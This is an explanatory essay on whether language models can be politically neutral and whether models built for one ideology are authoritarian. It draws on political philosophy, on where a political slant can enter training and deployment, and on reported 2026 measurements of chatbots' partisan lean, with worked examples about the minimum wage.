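# Can a language model be politically neutral, and is one built for a single ideology inherently authoritarian?

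## What do "neutral" and "authoritarian" mean when said of a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies have built these programs into assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions on almost any subject, including politics. Around 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom may have used conversational AI to inform their vote, according to a study cited in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025).

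Most of these assistants are general-purpose models, intended for many kinds of task. A few developers have instead built models to express a single ideology, a connected set of beliefs about how society should be ordered. People dispute whether a general-purpose model can be politically neutral and whether a model built for one ideology is inherently authoritarian. The words "neutral" and "authoritarian" come from arguments about governments and need some adjustment to apply to software.

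### One question and three answers

Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. The question is partly factual (what would happen to jobs and prices?) and partly moral (how much should the gains of workers who keep their jobs count against the losses of those who don't?).

A model whose developers aim at neutrality might give the main arguments on each side: the lowest-paid workers would earn more, but some employers might hire fewer of them or charge customers more. It would add that the effects depend heavily on the size of the increase and on local wages, point out where economists disagree, and let the user decide.

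The answer of a model with a political slant may look much the same at first. A slant is a consistent tendency to favour one political side over another, relative to some stated reference point. Here the model might write four sentences on the gains to workers and half a sentence on job losses, or describe one camp warmly and the other coldly, though every statement could be true. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that bias in general can lie in framing and in the choice of evidence even when the individual facts are correct. One lopsided answer proves little, because it takes many questions to show that the tendency is consistent.

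A single-ideology model gives a verdict and supports it with doctrine. A socialist model would answer that the minimum wage should rise, because employers otherwise pay workers less than their labour is worth. A libertarian model would answer that the state should not set the price of labour. If the user then asked for the opposing case, either model might or might not describe it fairly, and that difference is important in deciding whether to call the model "authoritarian".

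### Where an ideology can enter

Developers make a model in stages, and politics can get in at any of them.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. Ceron and colleagues sampled the training data of three open models and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of documents in the pretraining collections leaned either way, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6. This imbalance need not have been deliberate. A developer could also choose a collection for its politics, but the amount of text makes it hard to instill an ideology during pretraining. The main pretraining collection for OLMo 3, one of the three models, is about four terabytes, while the set of examples used in the next stage is three gigabytes.

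That next stage is fine-tuning, further training that changes how a pretrained model behaves. In the simplest form, developers collect sample requests with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers. The model can also pick up the outlook of whoever wrote them, without anyone noticing. In the OLMo 3 examples, Ceron and colleagues counted about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, though the two together made up less than 3% of the set. They also found that the stances in training data correlate closely with the stances in models' answers, but this can't by itself show that different data would have produced different answers. A developer who wants a socialist model can deliberately write a few thousand socialist answers, including the one on the minimum wage.

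Fine-tuning can also use ratings. In the standard method, as Anthropic describes it, paid workers choose which of two outputs they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the preferred ones. If most of the raters share the same politics, their choices will reflect it. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced much of this human work with written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers, the developers fine-tune it on the revisions, and a model then compares outputs in place of the workers. People oversee harmful outputs only through the list of principles, so whoever writes the list has a great deal of influence over the model's behaviour.

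A later variant rewards answers that come close to a described character. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives some of the descriptions, including one of an assistant that no one could identify from its answers as conservative or liberal. The technique isn't restricted to descriptions of that kind, so a political party could describe a loyal member and reward answers that come close to that description.

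Such training may also affect more than the subject it targets. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its models, states that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of what it is. It presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and gives no experiment to support it. If this is right, a developer who fine-tunes a model to take one position on wages may also change its answers on many other subjects.

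After a model is trained, the operator (the business deploying it) can still shape its answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions supplied before the user writes anything. Anthropic uses the system prompt to ask for balanced political answers and reports that this makes a substantial but unreliable difference. Businesses that build on Claude may also configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Askell and colleagues list balanced perspectives on controversial topics among the defaults that an operator can switch off, for instance on a site for debate practice. The same model can therefore give a two-sided answer about the minimum wage on one website and a partisan answer on another, with a different system prompt and no further training.

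Filters come last. They are separate programs that inspect a request or an answer and block or replace it. A filter can favor one side by accident, for example if it is meant to stop abuse but also catches words that one side ordinarily uses in arguments about immigration. It can also do so deliberately, for example by removing every mention of a banned party. An operator who fixes a model's political answers by prompt, filter or rule, regardless of what its training would have produced, is usually said to hard-code them. Web search can also introduce a slant. OpenAI left it out of its own evaluation of bias because separate systems find and select the sources, and those systems can be slanted even when the model is not.

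### Senses of "neutral"

Philosophers worked out the main senses of neutrality while arguing about the state, particularly whether it should stay neutral between conceptions of the good, meaning rival ideas of what makes a life go well. Alan Patten's 2012 article *Liberal Neutrality* defines several of these senses. They apply to language models if we replace "state" with "developer" and widen "conceptions of the good" to include political positions.

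Neutrality of aim means not trying to favour a side. It describes the people who build a model more than the model itself, and a team could fully meet this standard yet still release a slanted model because of lopsided training data, as described above. It is also hard to check, since a private company's aims are no easier to see than those of government officials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes that officials' aims are often mixed and not always visible, which has led some philosophers to look instead at the reasons officials give in public.

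Neutrality of justification means not relying on a contested view of the good life. A model's answer is not neutral in this sense if it says the minimum wage should rise because paid work is the centre of a dignified existence. An answer that supports the rise because the state would then spend less on topping up low pay may well be neutral, though it takes a side just as plainly.

Patten illustrates this weakness with an established church. Legislators might give the majority religion official status without thinking it true or valuable, only because the association makes the state look more legitimate to most citizens. Their aim and justification are both neutral in the required sense, yet the policy still looks like a clear departure from neutrality. Similarly, a company might tilt its model towards the governing party to win government contracts, while having no opinion about the party's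 ideas. One fix, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to rule out favouring a side as a means as well as an end.

Neutrality of effect means not favouring a side in practice, whatever anyone intended. Almost nothing meets this standard. Patten points out that even basic legal freedoms make life harder for dull and unpopular ways of living, which would keep more followers if people could not leave. A carefully balanced answer on the minimum wage can also fail, because if most of its readers have heard only the case for a rise, a fair statement of both cases will move some of them against it. Judging effects also requires a baseline, such as what users would have believed with no assistant or after reading a newspaper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of state neutrality generally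 mention this version only to set it aside. Effects are harder to set aside for an assistant that many voters consult, since its influence on them is a large part of why anyone worries about its politics.

Patten himself proposes comparing what each side receives, not how it fares afterwards. He imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. Many softball players use it, but there are too few cricketers to form a team. Patten counts this as neutral treatment because the town offered both groups the same thing, even though the effects are very unequal. He describes three ways for a state to achieve neutral treatment. It can stay out of an area altogether, provide only what nearly everyone uses (a fire service, for example), or help each group in its own way, such as by building a skating rink and a swimming pool as well as a skateboard park. He calls this last approach evenhandedness.

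A model could stay out of politics by declining every political question, but OpenAI counts political refusals without a valid reason as a form of bias. Anthropic trains and tests its models for "political even-handedness", which it defines as engaging with opposed viewpoints at equal depth and with equal quality of analysis. Its test gives a model requests on the same topic from two opposing perspectives and compares the responses. A model would score low if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. If one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another asks for one against it, both essays can be thoroughly one-sided, as long as they are about equally good.

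This standard is attractive because an outsider can apply it to a model's answers without knowing anyone's motives or tracking voters. But someone has to choose the pairs, and a model could treat the Democratic and Republican positions on wages exactly alike while offering nothing useful to a user who wants to abolish the minimum wage. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and its test dealt mainly with disputes in the United States. Even-handedness is best understood as a workable substitute for neutrality, which *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues developers can approximate but never reach.

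### Senses of "authoritarian"

Political scientists mostly use "authoritarian" to describe regimes. Glasius and Michaelsen (2018), in *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere*, apply it to practices instead, so an agency in a democracy or a company working with a government can engage in one. In Democratic Audit's *Taking off the blinkers* (2018), Glasius defines an authoritarian practice as an organised pattern of action that sabotages accountability to the people a political actor has control over, by disabling their access to information, their voice, or both. Accountability here means that those in power have to explain themselves, that others can question and judge them, and that they may face consequences.

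Glasius and Michaelsen's main case comes from the United States, where officials repeatedly denied the extent of the National Security Agency's collection of communications data. They class the surveillance itself as illiberal because it violates individuals' privacy, and the secrecy and false denials as authoritarian because nobody can hold a government to account for a programme whose extent it denies.

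"Authoritarian" can describe what a language model's answers recommend, how the model deals with dissent, or what somebody uses it for. The wage question can illustrate all three.

Authoritarian content is an answer that favours unchecked authority or the suppression of opposition, such as one saying that the government should raise the minimum wage by decree and jail any employer who campaigns against it. Authoritarian conduct is declining to state, or misrepresenting, views that dissent from the model's own line. For example, a user asks for the best case against raising the minimum wage, and the model replies that no honest person has ever made one. A state or an owner exercises authoritarian control when it uses a model to limit what people can learn or say, without being accountable for doing so. For example, a labour ministry might make one assistant the only one available on school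 and library computers, have it withhold the unemployment figures, and keep its instructions secret from the courts and the press.

A model can be authoritarian in one of these senses but not in others. A general-purpose model that writes a dictator's speech for a novelist produces authoritarian content but is not otherwise authoritarian. A libertarian model that refuses to describe the case for a minimum wage is authoritarian in its conduct, though its doctrine is about freedom. The ministry's assistant could be authoritarian without ever praising a strong leader. A trade union could run an openly labelled socialist assistant that always argues for a higher wage but is not authoritarian in any of these senses, because it states the employers' case fairly on request and is one website among thousands.

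Only control is clearly an authoritarian practice under Glasius's definition, which requires a political actor with power over the people affected. Calling a model authoritarian for its conduct uses the word more loosely. A model that distorts the opposing case does little to cut people off from information if it runs on a site that anyone can leave, but the distortion matters a great deal if the model is the only assistant that the ministry allows.

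Openness also matters. Askell and colleagues treat accountability and transparency as key questions in judging whether a use of power is legitimate, and their examples of illegitimate uses include undermining citizens' access to accurate information and building hidden loyalties into AI systems. The union's assistant has a loyalty that is disclosed on its label. A supposedly general-purpose model with secret instructions to favour the union would have a hidden one, even if its answers on the minimum wage were identical.

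Private owners are the hardest to classify. Glasius and Michaelsen leave open whether the secret algorithms of companies such as Facebook and Google count as authoritarian. They say it would depend on whether the companies withhold or distort information in patterned and organised ways, and an occasional gloss on the facts would not qualify. By that test, a developer whose model occasionally misstates the case against a higher wage has a defective product, but a developer who secretly instructs the model to misstate it every time is much closer to being authoritarian.

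## Is political neutrality possible in principle?

A language model cannot be politically neutral if that means giving answers that favour nobody by any standard. It can be neutral in a weaker sense, but its developer has to specify which groups it should be neutral between, and in what respect.

### Choices that every answer involves

A model that answers a question about the minimum wage in 300 words has to leave out almost everything. It might mention the cashier whose pay goes up, the teenager who doesn't get hired or the customer who pays more for lunch, and each of these supports one side of the debate. Its wording can also suggest a side, since "living wage" and "wage mandate" can refer to the same law but few people would use both. The model also has to limit the range of opinions it covers. A reply that only compares a small increase with a large one leaves out everyone who would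 abolish the minimum wage.

Staying silent doesn't make a model neutral. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, retells an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. The father knows that the older, stronger child will win whether he helps neither or helps both equally. Similarly, if a model won't discuss the minimum wage, the side with the larger advertising budget keeps its advantage.

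Sticking to the facts doesn't make a model neutral either, because some factual disputes divide along party lines. If one party's supporters mostly deny that human activity causes climate change, a model that reports the evidence will sound partisan to them, but omitting it would withhold true information. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) suspect that most disputes about facts are really about which sources to trust and how to interpret them. They also reject defining a neutral model as one that never changes anybody's mind, since it would have to hide the facts that people would find most persuasive.

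The political centre also changes over time and differs between countries. British Conservatives opposed the national minimum wage when a Labour government introduced it in the late 1990s, but in 2016 a Conservative government brought in a higher rate and called it the National Living Wage. Most Americans would hear a call to abolish the legal minimum wage as libertarian, but Sweden has none, and its trade unions want to keep it that way because they prefer to negotiate pay themselves.

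### Raz and Rawls on aim and effect

The best-known philosophical argument against neutrality is in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in a section called "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". Raz sets a demanding standard, which Iwasa quotes and defends. To be neutral between two parties, you must be able to affect how they fare, you must help or hinder them equally, and you must do so because the effect is equal. If the effects are equal by accident, you are neutral only as a by-product.

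Raz then asks what counts as hindering. His example is Uruguay, which had no relations with either side in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose Uruguay could supply both countries with something useful, but only one of them is short of it. If withholding help is a way of hindering, Uruguay has to start supplying that country to stay neutral. Yet most people would say that starting to supply one side in the middle of a war breaks neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline, and Raz argues that there are always several baselines and no rational grounds for preferring one.

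Language models raise the same difficulty. Suppose supporters of a higher minimum wage already have plenty of good leaflets and opponents have hardly any. A model that writes good leaflets for anyone who asks favours nobody in what it gives each user, but compared with having no such model, it helps the opponents more.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline is what the warring countries could rationally expect. If neither was counting on Uruguay's help, Uruguay hinders neither by staying out. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. Sadurski's reply seems more promising for a commercial product than for a war, because a developer can publish what users should expect and outsiders can check whether the model meets those expectations. Publishing them would settle which baseline the developer is using, but not whether it is the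 right one.

In *Political Liberalism*, the liberal philosopher John Rawls (2005) accepts a version of neutrality of aim toward comprehensive doctrines (roughly, people's overall views of what is right and good), but he doesn't require equal effects. He thought that even a just constitution would inevitably help some doctrines gain followers and cause others to lose them. He also limited who could expect accommodation. Doctrines of autocracy and dictatorship, which reject constitutional democracy, are in his terms politically unreasonable.

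A model that followed Rawls's approach would not try to promote either side of the wage debate, but its developers would accept that it might still shift votes. Iwasa dismisses this kind of neutrality as rhetoric. Much of the disagreement is over the word "neutral", since Raz and Rawls both think that equal effects cannot be achieved. They differ on whether a state should be called neutral merely because it does not deliberately take sides.

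Iwasa adds an argument from arithmetic. Suppose one person wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6. The state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is equally far from both. If a third person arrives who wants exactly 1, supplying 1 now favours the newcomer, and no other number is equally far from all three. Iwasa points out that the state could get closer to neutrality by supplying 1,000, since everyone would then be about equally far from what they want, but nobody wants 1,000. A model that refuses all political questions is in much the same position. The argument shows that the middle of a debate isn't neutral, because moderates hold that position. However, it only rules out neutrality as equal distance, and a model can treat three people alike without being equally far from their opinions.

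Another objection, which Iwasa quotes from the legal scholar Michael Perry, is that any justification of neutral politics takes sides against people who want politics to be, say, theocratic or Stalinist. Patten accepts this but doesn't think it undermines neutrality. In his view, neutrality is a "downstream" value, which rests on other values that needn't be neutral. The United States might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway only to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral in the quarrel. Likewise, a company might want a balanced model because it believes in democracy or wants customers from both parties.

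Patten defends neutrality because he thinks people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the lives they want. It follows that neutrality can give way to something more important, and that the state doesn't owe it to views that would deny others the same opportunity. A developer who reasons this way can decline to treat democracy and dictatorship neutrally without being inconsistent.

### Eight approximations and their costs

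*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, by Jillian Fisher and colleagues, applies several of these arguments to language models and adds some technical ones. Training can introduce a slant, and because models produce their answers partly by chance, even a model that was neutral on average could give a particular user a slanted answer.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. The first four in the table apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the models that people use.

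| Approximation | What happens with the minimum wage | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Usefulness, and sometimes information that people need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model gives a related fact, such as the current rate | Clarity, and some users may read the fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all the reasonable views | Brevity, and weak arguments can look as good as strong ones |
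| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels its answer as slanted | Impartiality |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users alike, whoever they are | Personalisation |
| Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's own slant | Impartiality, and exposure to opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | Impartiality, and the slant may sway even users who know about it |
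| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different slants | Clarity and safety, since models will contradict each other and some may spread misinformation |

The paper rates each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control over what they see. None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on users' control. It is a weaker standard than it sounds, because a model that promoted socialism to every user in the same words would meet the part of the definition about who is asking.

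Output transparency, reflective neutrality and system transparency all fail on fairness, which Fisher and colleagues define as the impartial treatment of all viewpoints and use to judge how close a model comes to true neutrality. It is odd to call them approximations of neutrality, because the two forms of transparency disclose a model's slant and reflective neutrality gives users a slant they already like. Some of the eight approximations are also incompatible. For example, uniform neutrality requires a model to give a union organiser and a restaurant owner the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires different answers.

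Neutrality through diversity is the form of neutrality most relevant to models built for a single ideology. If a socialist model, a libertarian model and several others were all easy to find, the collection could be roughly neutral even though no model in it was. Users would need to know each model's slant, but Fisher and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers rarely disclosed slants and that most models leaned the same way.

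The paper includes a decision tree to help developers choose among the techniques for single answers. If the user asks where to vote, the model answers directly. If the user asks for an opinion on gun control, the model gives the main views, because there are few enough to summarise. If the user asks who the best president was, a balanced overview isn't feasible, so the model avoids a direct answer or gives partial information. One branch separates questions that people still debate from those they don't, such as whether to have slavery. The tree is a sensible guide for easy cases, but somebody still has to decide which debates are open, and the parties often disagree about that.

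### Degrees, populations and procedures

Fisher and colleagues' argument depends on neutrality coming in degrees, although their paper's title sounds final. They quote Raz, who wrote that one can deviate from complete neutrality "to a greater or lesser extent", but Iwasa reads Raz as saying that we can't even approximate neutrality. Both readings may be right, if degrees of neutrality make sense only once we have fixed a baseline. Many practical comparisons don't need a precise baseline. An answer with four sentences for one side and half a sentence for the other is less balanced than one with four and three, on almost any way of counting.

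Stray and colleagues define neutrality relative to a population. For a disputed question, they ask people on each side how much they approve of various answers. They discard an answer if another would raise one side's average approval without lowering the other's. The remaining answers form a Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one on it with the smallest gap between the two sides' average approval. Without the discarding step, a refusal that annoyed both sides equally could count as neutral.

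The team tested this definition on 7,434 people in the United States and 20 disputed policies, including the minimum wage, and scored approval from 0 to 1. These are the averages for three kinds of answer that a model wrote on request:

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
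| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Compared with an answer that simply agreed with one side, an answer that included both sides got slightly less approval from that side and far more from the other. The drop was larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. The researchers attributed this to people objecting to the other side appearing at all.

This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can still agree about what makes a fair answer, but not that such answers are true. Stray and colleagues chose policies on which people's values differ. They expect people to mark down misleading arguments from the other side, but leave testing this to future work. Their definition also depends on a judgment about how much each person should count. If 70% of people support a policy and 30% oppose it, aiming for equal approval from both sides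 gives each opponent more than twice the weight of each supporter. The researchers defend this as a protection for minorities and note that a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size.

Neutrality can also be procedural, as in the neutral treatment Patten favours, which is judged by what each side receives. A language model is neutral in this sense if it helps each side equally.

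*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) turns this idea into standards for different kinds of request. If a user asks the model to argue for one side, the neutral response is to do so faithfully rather than refuse. If a question rests on a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting. If the user asks what the government should do, the model should present a balance of views without steering the user toward one. A model could meet all of these standards and still move public opinion, for instance if far more people ask for essays on one side than the other.

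Raz distinguished narrow neutrality, which covers only what the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything that could help them in it, including food. He would probably call a model narrowly neutral if it wrote equally good leaflets for unions and employers, even if it also saved the employers many hours of bookkeeping that they could use for their campaign. Raz thought that a state would need comprehensive neutrality, because a conflict over how to live involves the whole of life. Sadurski disagreed, arguing that narrow neutrality suits some conflicts because they are limited. A dispute about wage rates looks limited in this way, so equal help with political tasks seems a reasonable standard for a model that people consult about it.

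### Three ways to divide 300 words

Even a procedural standard has to specify how much of an answer each view gets. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, defines a neutral article as one that presents all significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally". This definition doesn't specify what each view's share of the space should be proportional to.

Suppose a country is debating a large rise in its minimum wage. All the numbers here are invented. In polls, 70% of the public favour the rise and 30% oppose it. Of 20 good studies of similar rises, 15 found heavy job losses and five found few. A model has 300 words to write about the debate.

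| Rule | Words for the rise | Words against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | 150 | 150 |
| Space in proportion to evidence | 75 | 225 |
| Space in proportion to public support | 210 | 90 |

A reader who expected one of these rules would see an answer written under another as biased. If the studies had found the opposite, the evidence rule would favour the rise by the same margin.

How much space each position gets under an equal split depends on how many sides we count. In a debate over raising the minimum wage, if we divide the opponents into people who would keep the current wage and people who would abolish it, giving each of the three groups 100 words puts 200 words against the rise and 100 for it. Equal space can also make a badly supported factual claim look as credible as a well-supported one.

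Allocating space in proportion to evidence works well for estimating how many jobs a rise in the wage would eliminate, but less well for deciding whether the wage should rise. Someone could fully accept the 15 studies and still favour the rise because they care more about better pay for the workers who keep their jobs. If the model treats each study as an argument against the rise, its answer assumes that jobs matter more than pay.

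Giving each view space in proportion to its public support avoids that assumption, but gives the most space to arguments that people have probably already heard. It would also give a false view more space than a true one if the false view were more popular, and the model would have to change its answer whenever the polls changed.

A developer could combine the three, using evidence for factual claims, public support to decide which positions to include, and equal space among the positions that qualify. For the second step, Stray and colleagues suggest a rule under which an answer with room for k positions must represent any group of like-minded people that makes up at least 1/k of the population. With room for five positions, the threshold is 20%, so if only 10% of the country wanted to abolish the minimum wage, the rule wouldn't guarantee that their view is included.

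This seems better than any single rule, but it doesn't remove the conflict. In the invented country, the factual part of the answer would report that most studies found heavy job losses. Even if the model then gave both sides equal space, many readers would end up less supportive of the rise. The model could prevent this only by playing down the evidence, and accuracy should take priority. A developer who puts accuracy first gives up neutrality of effect, as Rawls did.

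### How a slant score can change sign

The choice of population matters just as much when measuring slant. A simple slant score is the distance between a model's answer and a reference point. One common-sense reference point is the median voter, who has half the country on each side.

Suppose raters judge that a model's answer on the minimum wage leans towards setting it at 55% of the typical wage. The median voter would set it at 45% in Country A and 65% in Country B. All of these numbers are invented. The slant score is the answer's figure minus the median voter's, so a positive score means the model is to the left of the median voter and a negative score means it is to the right.

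- In Country A the score is 55 − 45 = +10, so the model leans left.
- In Country B the score is 55 − 65 = −10, so the same answer leans right.

A shift in public opinion over time can have the same effect. If the median voter in Country A moved from 45% to 60% over ten years, the score would go from +10 to −5 even if the model's answers stayed the same.

No single answer can score zero in both countries. The developer could make the model score zero in both by writing a separate answer for each, leaning towards 45% in Country A and 65% in Country B. But people in the two countries would then get different answers to the same question, which violates uniform neutrality. Iwasa also points out that the median voter holds a position, so a score of zero means only that the model agrees with that voter.

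Comparisons between models do not depend on the reference point. If a second model leans towards 50%, its score is +5 in Country A and −15 in Country B, but it is five points to the right of the first model in both. Researchers can therefore tell which of two models leans further left on this scale without first agreeing on what counts as neutral.

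## How is political slant measured, and what do the measurements show?

In most tests, language models lean left by American standards. The size of the lean depends heavily on what the testers ask the models to do, and some changes to a test reverse the lean. Researchers mainly use four methods. They give models political questionnaires, compare models' answers with opinion surveys, ask people from different parties to rate the answers, or request the same help on behalf of opposing sides.

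### Tests from 2026

The most lopsided results of 2026 came from forcing models to choose candidates. In October, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Elon Musk's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in the US midterm elections. The prompt asked for one name and told the models not to hedge. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times for each of 479 races. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, took the counts from Convovo's published data, and they work out as follows:

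| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Among the answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, GPT recommended the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time. Counting every answer, including refusals, those figures fall to 75% and 66%. Both models often went against the local majority. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT recommended the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok recommended the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

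This is strong evidence of a partisan tendency in that set-up, but weak evidence about ordinary use, because Convovo used the interface for software developers, and the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. The results also changed when Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes at once, the test can't show whether Grok's earlier picks came from its searches, which had turned up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers.

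People also rarely ask a chatbot how to vote. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

In June, The Washington Post tested models with questions closer to ordinary political ones. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the newspaper asked about subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini gave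 both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 gave both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left in 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce these results, and Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more room to include context. The 30-word limit probably made the answers more one-sided, but Gemini usually fitted both sides into it. The newspaper also asked each question five times and found that the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable.

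Counting the sides in an answer has a different weakness. It can't show whether the second side deserved the space. Gemini gave arguments for and against using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. The other models gave no argument for conquest, and they were arguably right.

Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the Post's test, but it gave wholly left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Four months later, in a different test, Grok 4.7 nearly always recommended Republicans. The tests used different versions of Grok and different tasks, so the difference in results could be due to the version, the task, or both.

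Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a third test from that year, based on Swedish politics. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 issues, such as whether to nationalise schools or cut taxes. The tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, and produced just over 148,000 texts. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue, then compared the results with the parties' positions in the autumn election campaign.

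Five of the six models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, and none clearly favoured one party. GPT stood out for mostly producing neutral texts, and Grok for deviating on migration, crime and gender. These results are compatible with the American ones, because the Swedish middle is well to the left of the American one. An average position near the middle can also hide strong stances. A model that sided with the left on half the issues and with the right on the other half would land in the middle without being neutral on any of them.

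*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' positions on real motions in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments with how parties had voted on them. It found centre-left and progressive tendencies across the models, and a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

### Political questionnaires

Questionnaires are the oldest and cheapest of the four methods. The best known is the Political Compass Test, a quiz made for people. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a set of 62 statements that places the respondent on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. A researcher gives the model one statement at a time, tells it to pick a fixed option from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then converts the choices to numbers and combines them into a position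 on each axis. If the statement were "A minimum wage does more harm than good", disagreeing would move the model left on the economic axis.

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 such tests to 24 conversational models. Most tests placed most of the models left of centre. Later work with larger sets of questions gave similar results. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,500 political statements from the software company Promptfoo. Every leading model scored left of centre on it in 2025, and Claude Opus 4 came closest to neutral. For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings gave seven chatbots quizzes to see whether they had changed along with politics in Washington. Only Grok had changed noticeably.

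A model with no consistent position can also score near the centre on a questionnaire, because left-wing and right-wing answers given at random roughly cancel out. Rozado found that base models, which have been through pretraining but not fine-tuning, scored near the centre but often answered incoherently, so he called those results inconclusive. In a follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he gave each model three tests, ten times each, and averaged the results. The base models again scored near the centre, though his three other methods showed them leaning very slightly left.

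Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, raised the more basic objection that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to pick an option, while real users don't usually give chatbots multiple-choice surveys. They found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced the choice, with paraphrases of the statements, and when the models could reply in their own words.

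This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a model will tell a user about a particular policy. It matters less for the finding that models generally lean left, which doesn't rest on a single quiz or wording. Rozado found much the same direction across his 11 tests, and the results of the comparison with European parliaments held up when the researchers paraphrased the prompts. Many small changes in individual answers can still leave the average unchanged.

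Even a stable questionnaire score shows only which options a model picks. Two models could both choose "strongly agree" on raising the minimum wage, even if one explains the opposing case well when asked and the other misrepresents it.

### Comparison with opinion surveys

A questionnaire's designers choose where its centre lies. Opinion surveys instead use real people's answers as the reference point. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak (2023) gave models questions from high-quality American polls and compared the models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups.

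The comparison needs a way to measure how far apart two sets of answers are. Suppose a poll asks whether the minimum wage should rise. A researcher can ask the model many times, or read off the probability that the model assigns to each option, to get a spread of answers like the one from a group of people. All of these numbers are invented:

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
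| Strongly favour | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Somewhat favour | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Somewhat oppose | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Strongly oppose | 5% | 40% | 5% |

The usual measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the least shifting needed to turn one column into another. To make the model's column match the Democrats', we could move 5% of its answers up one step, from "somewhat favour" to "strongly favour", and another 5% up two steps, from "somewhat oppose" to "strongly favour". The total is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15 steps. Matching the Republicans takes 1.25 steps. Dividing by three, the largest possible distance on a four-point scale, gives 0.05 for the Democrats and 0.42 for the Republicans, so the model is much closer to the Democrats on this question.

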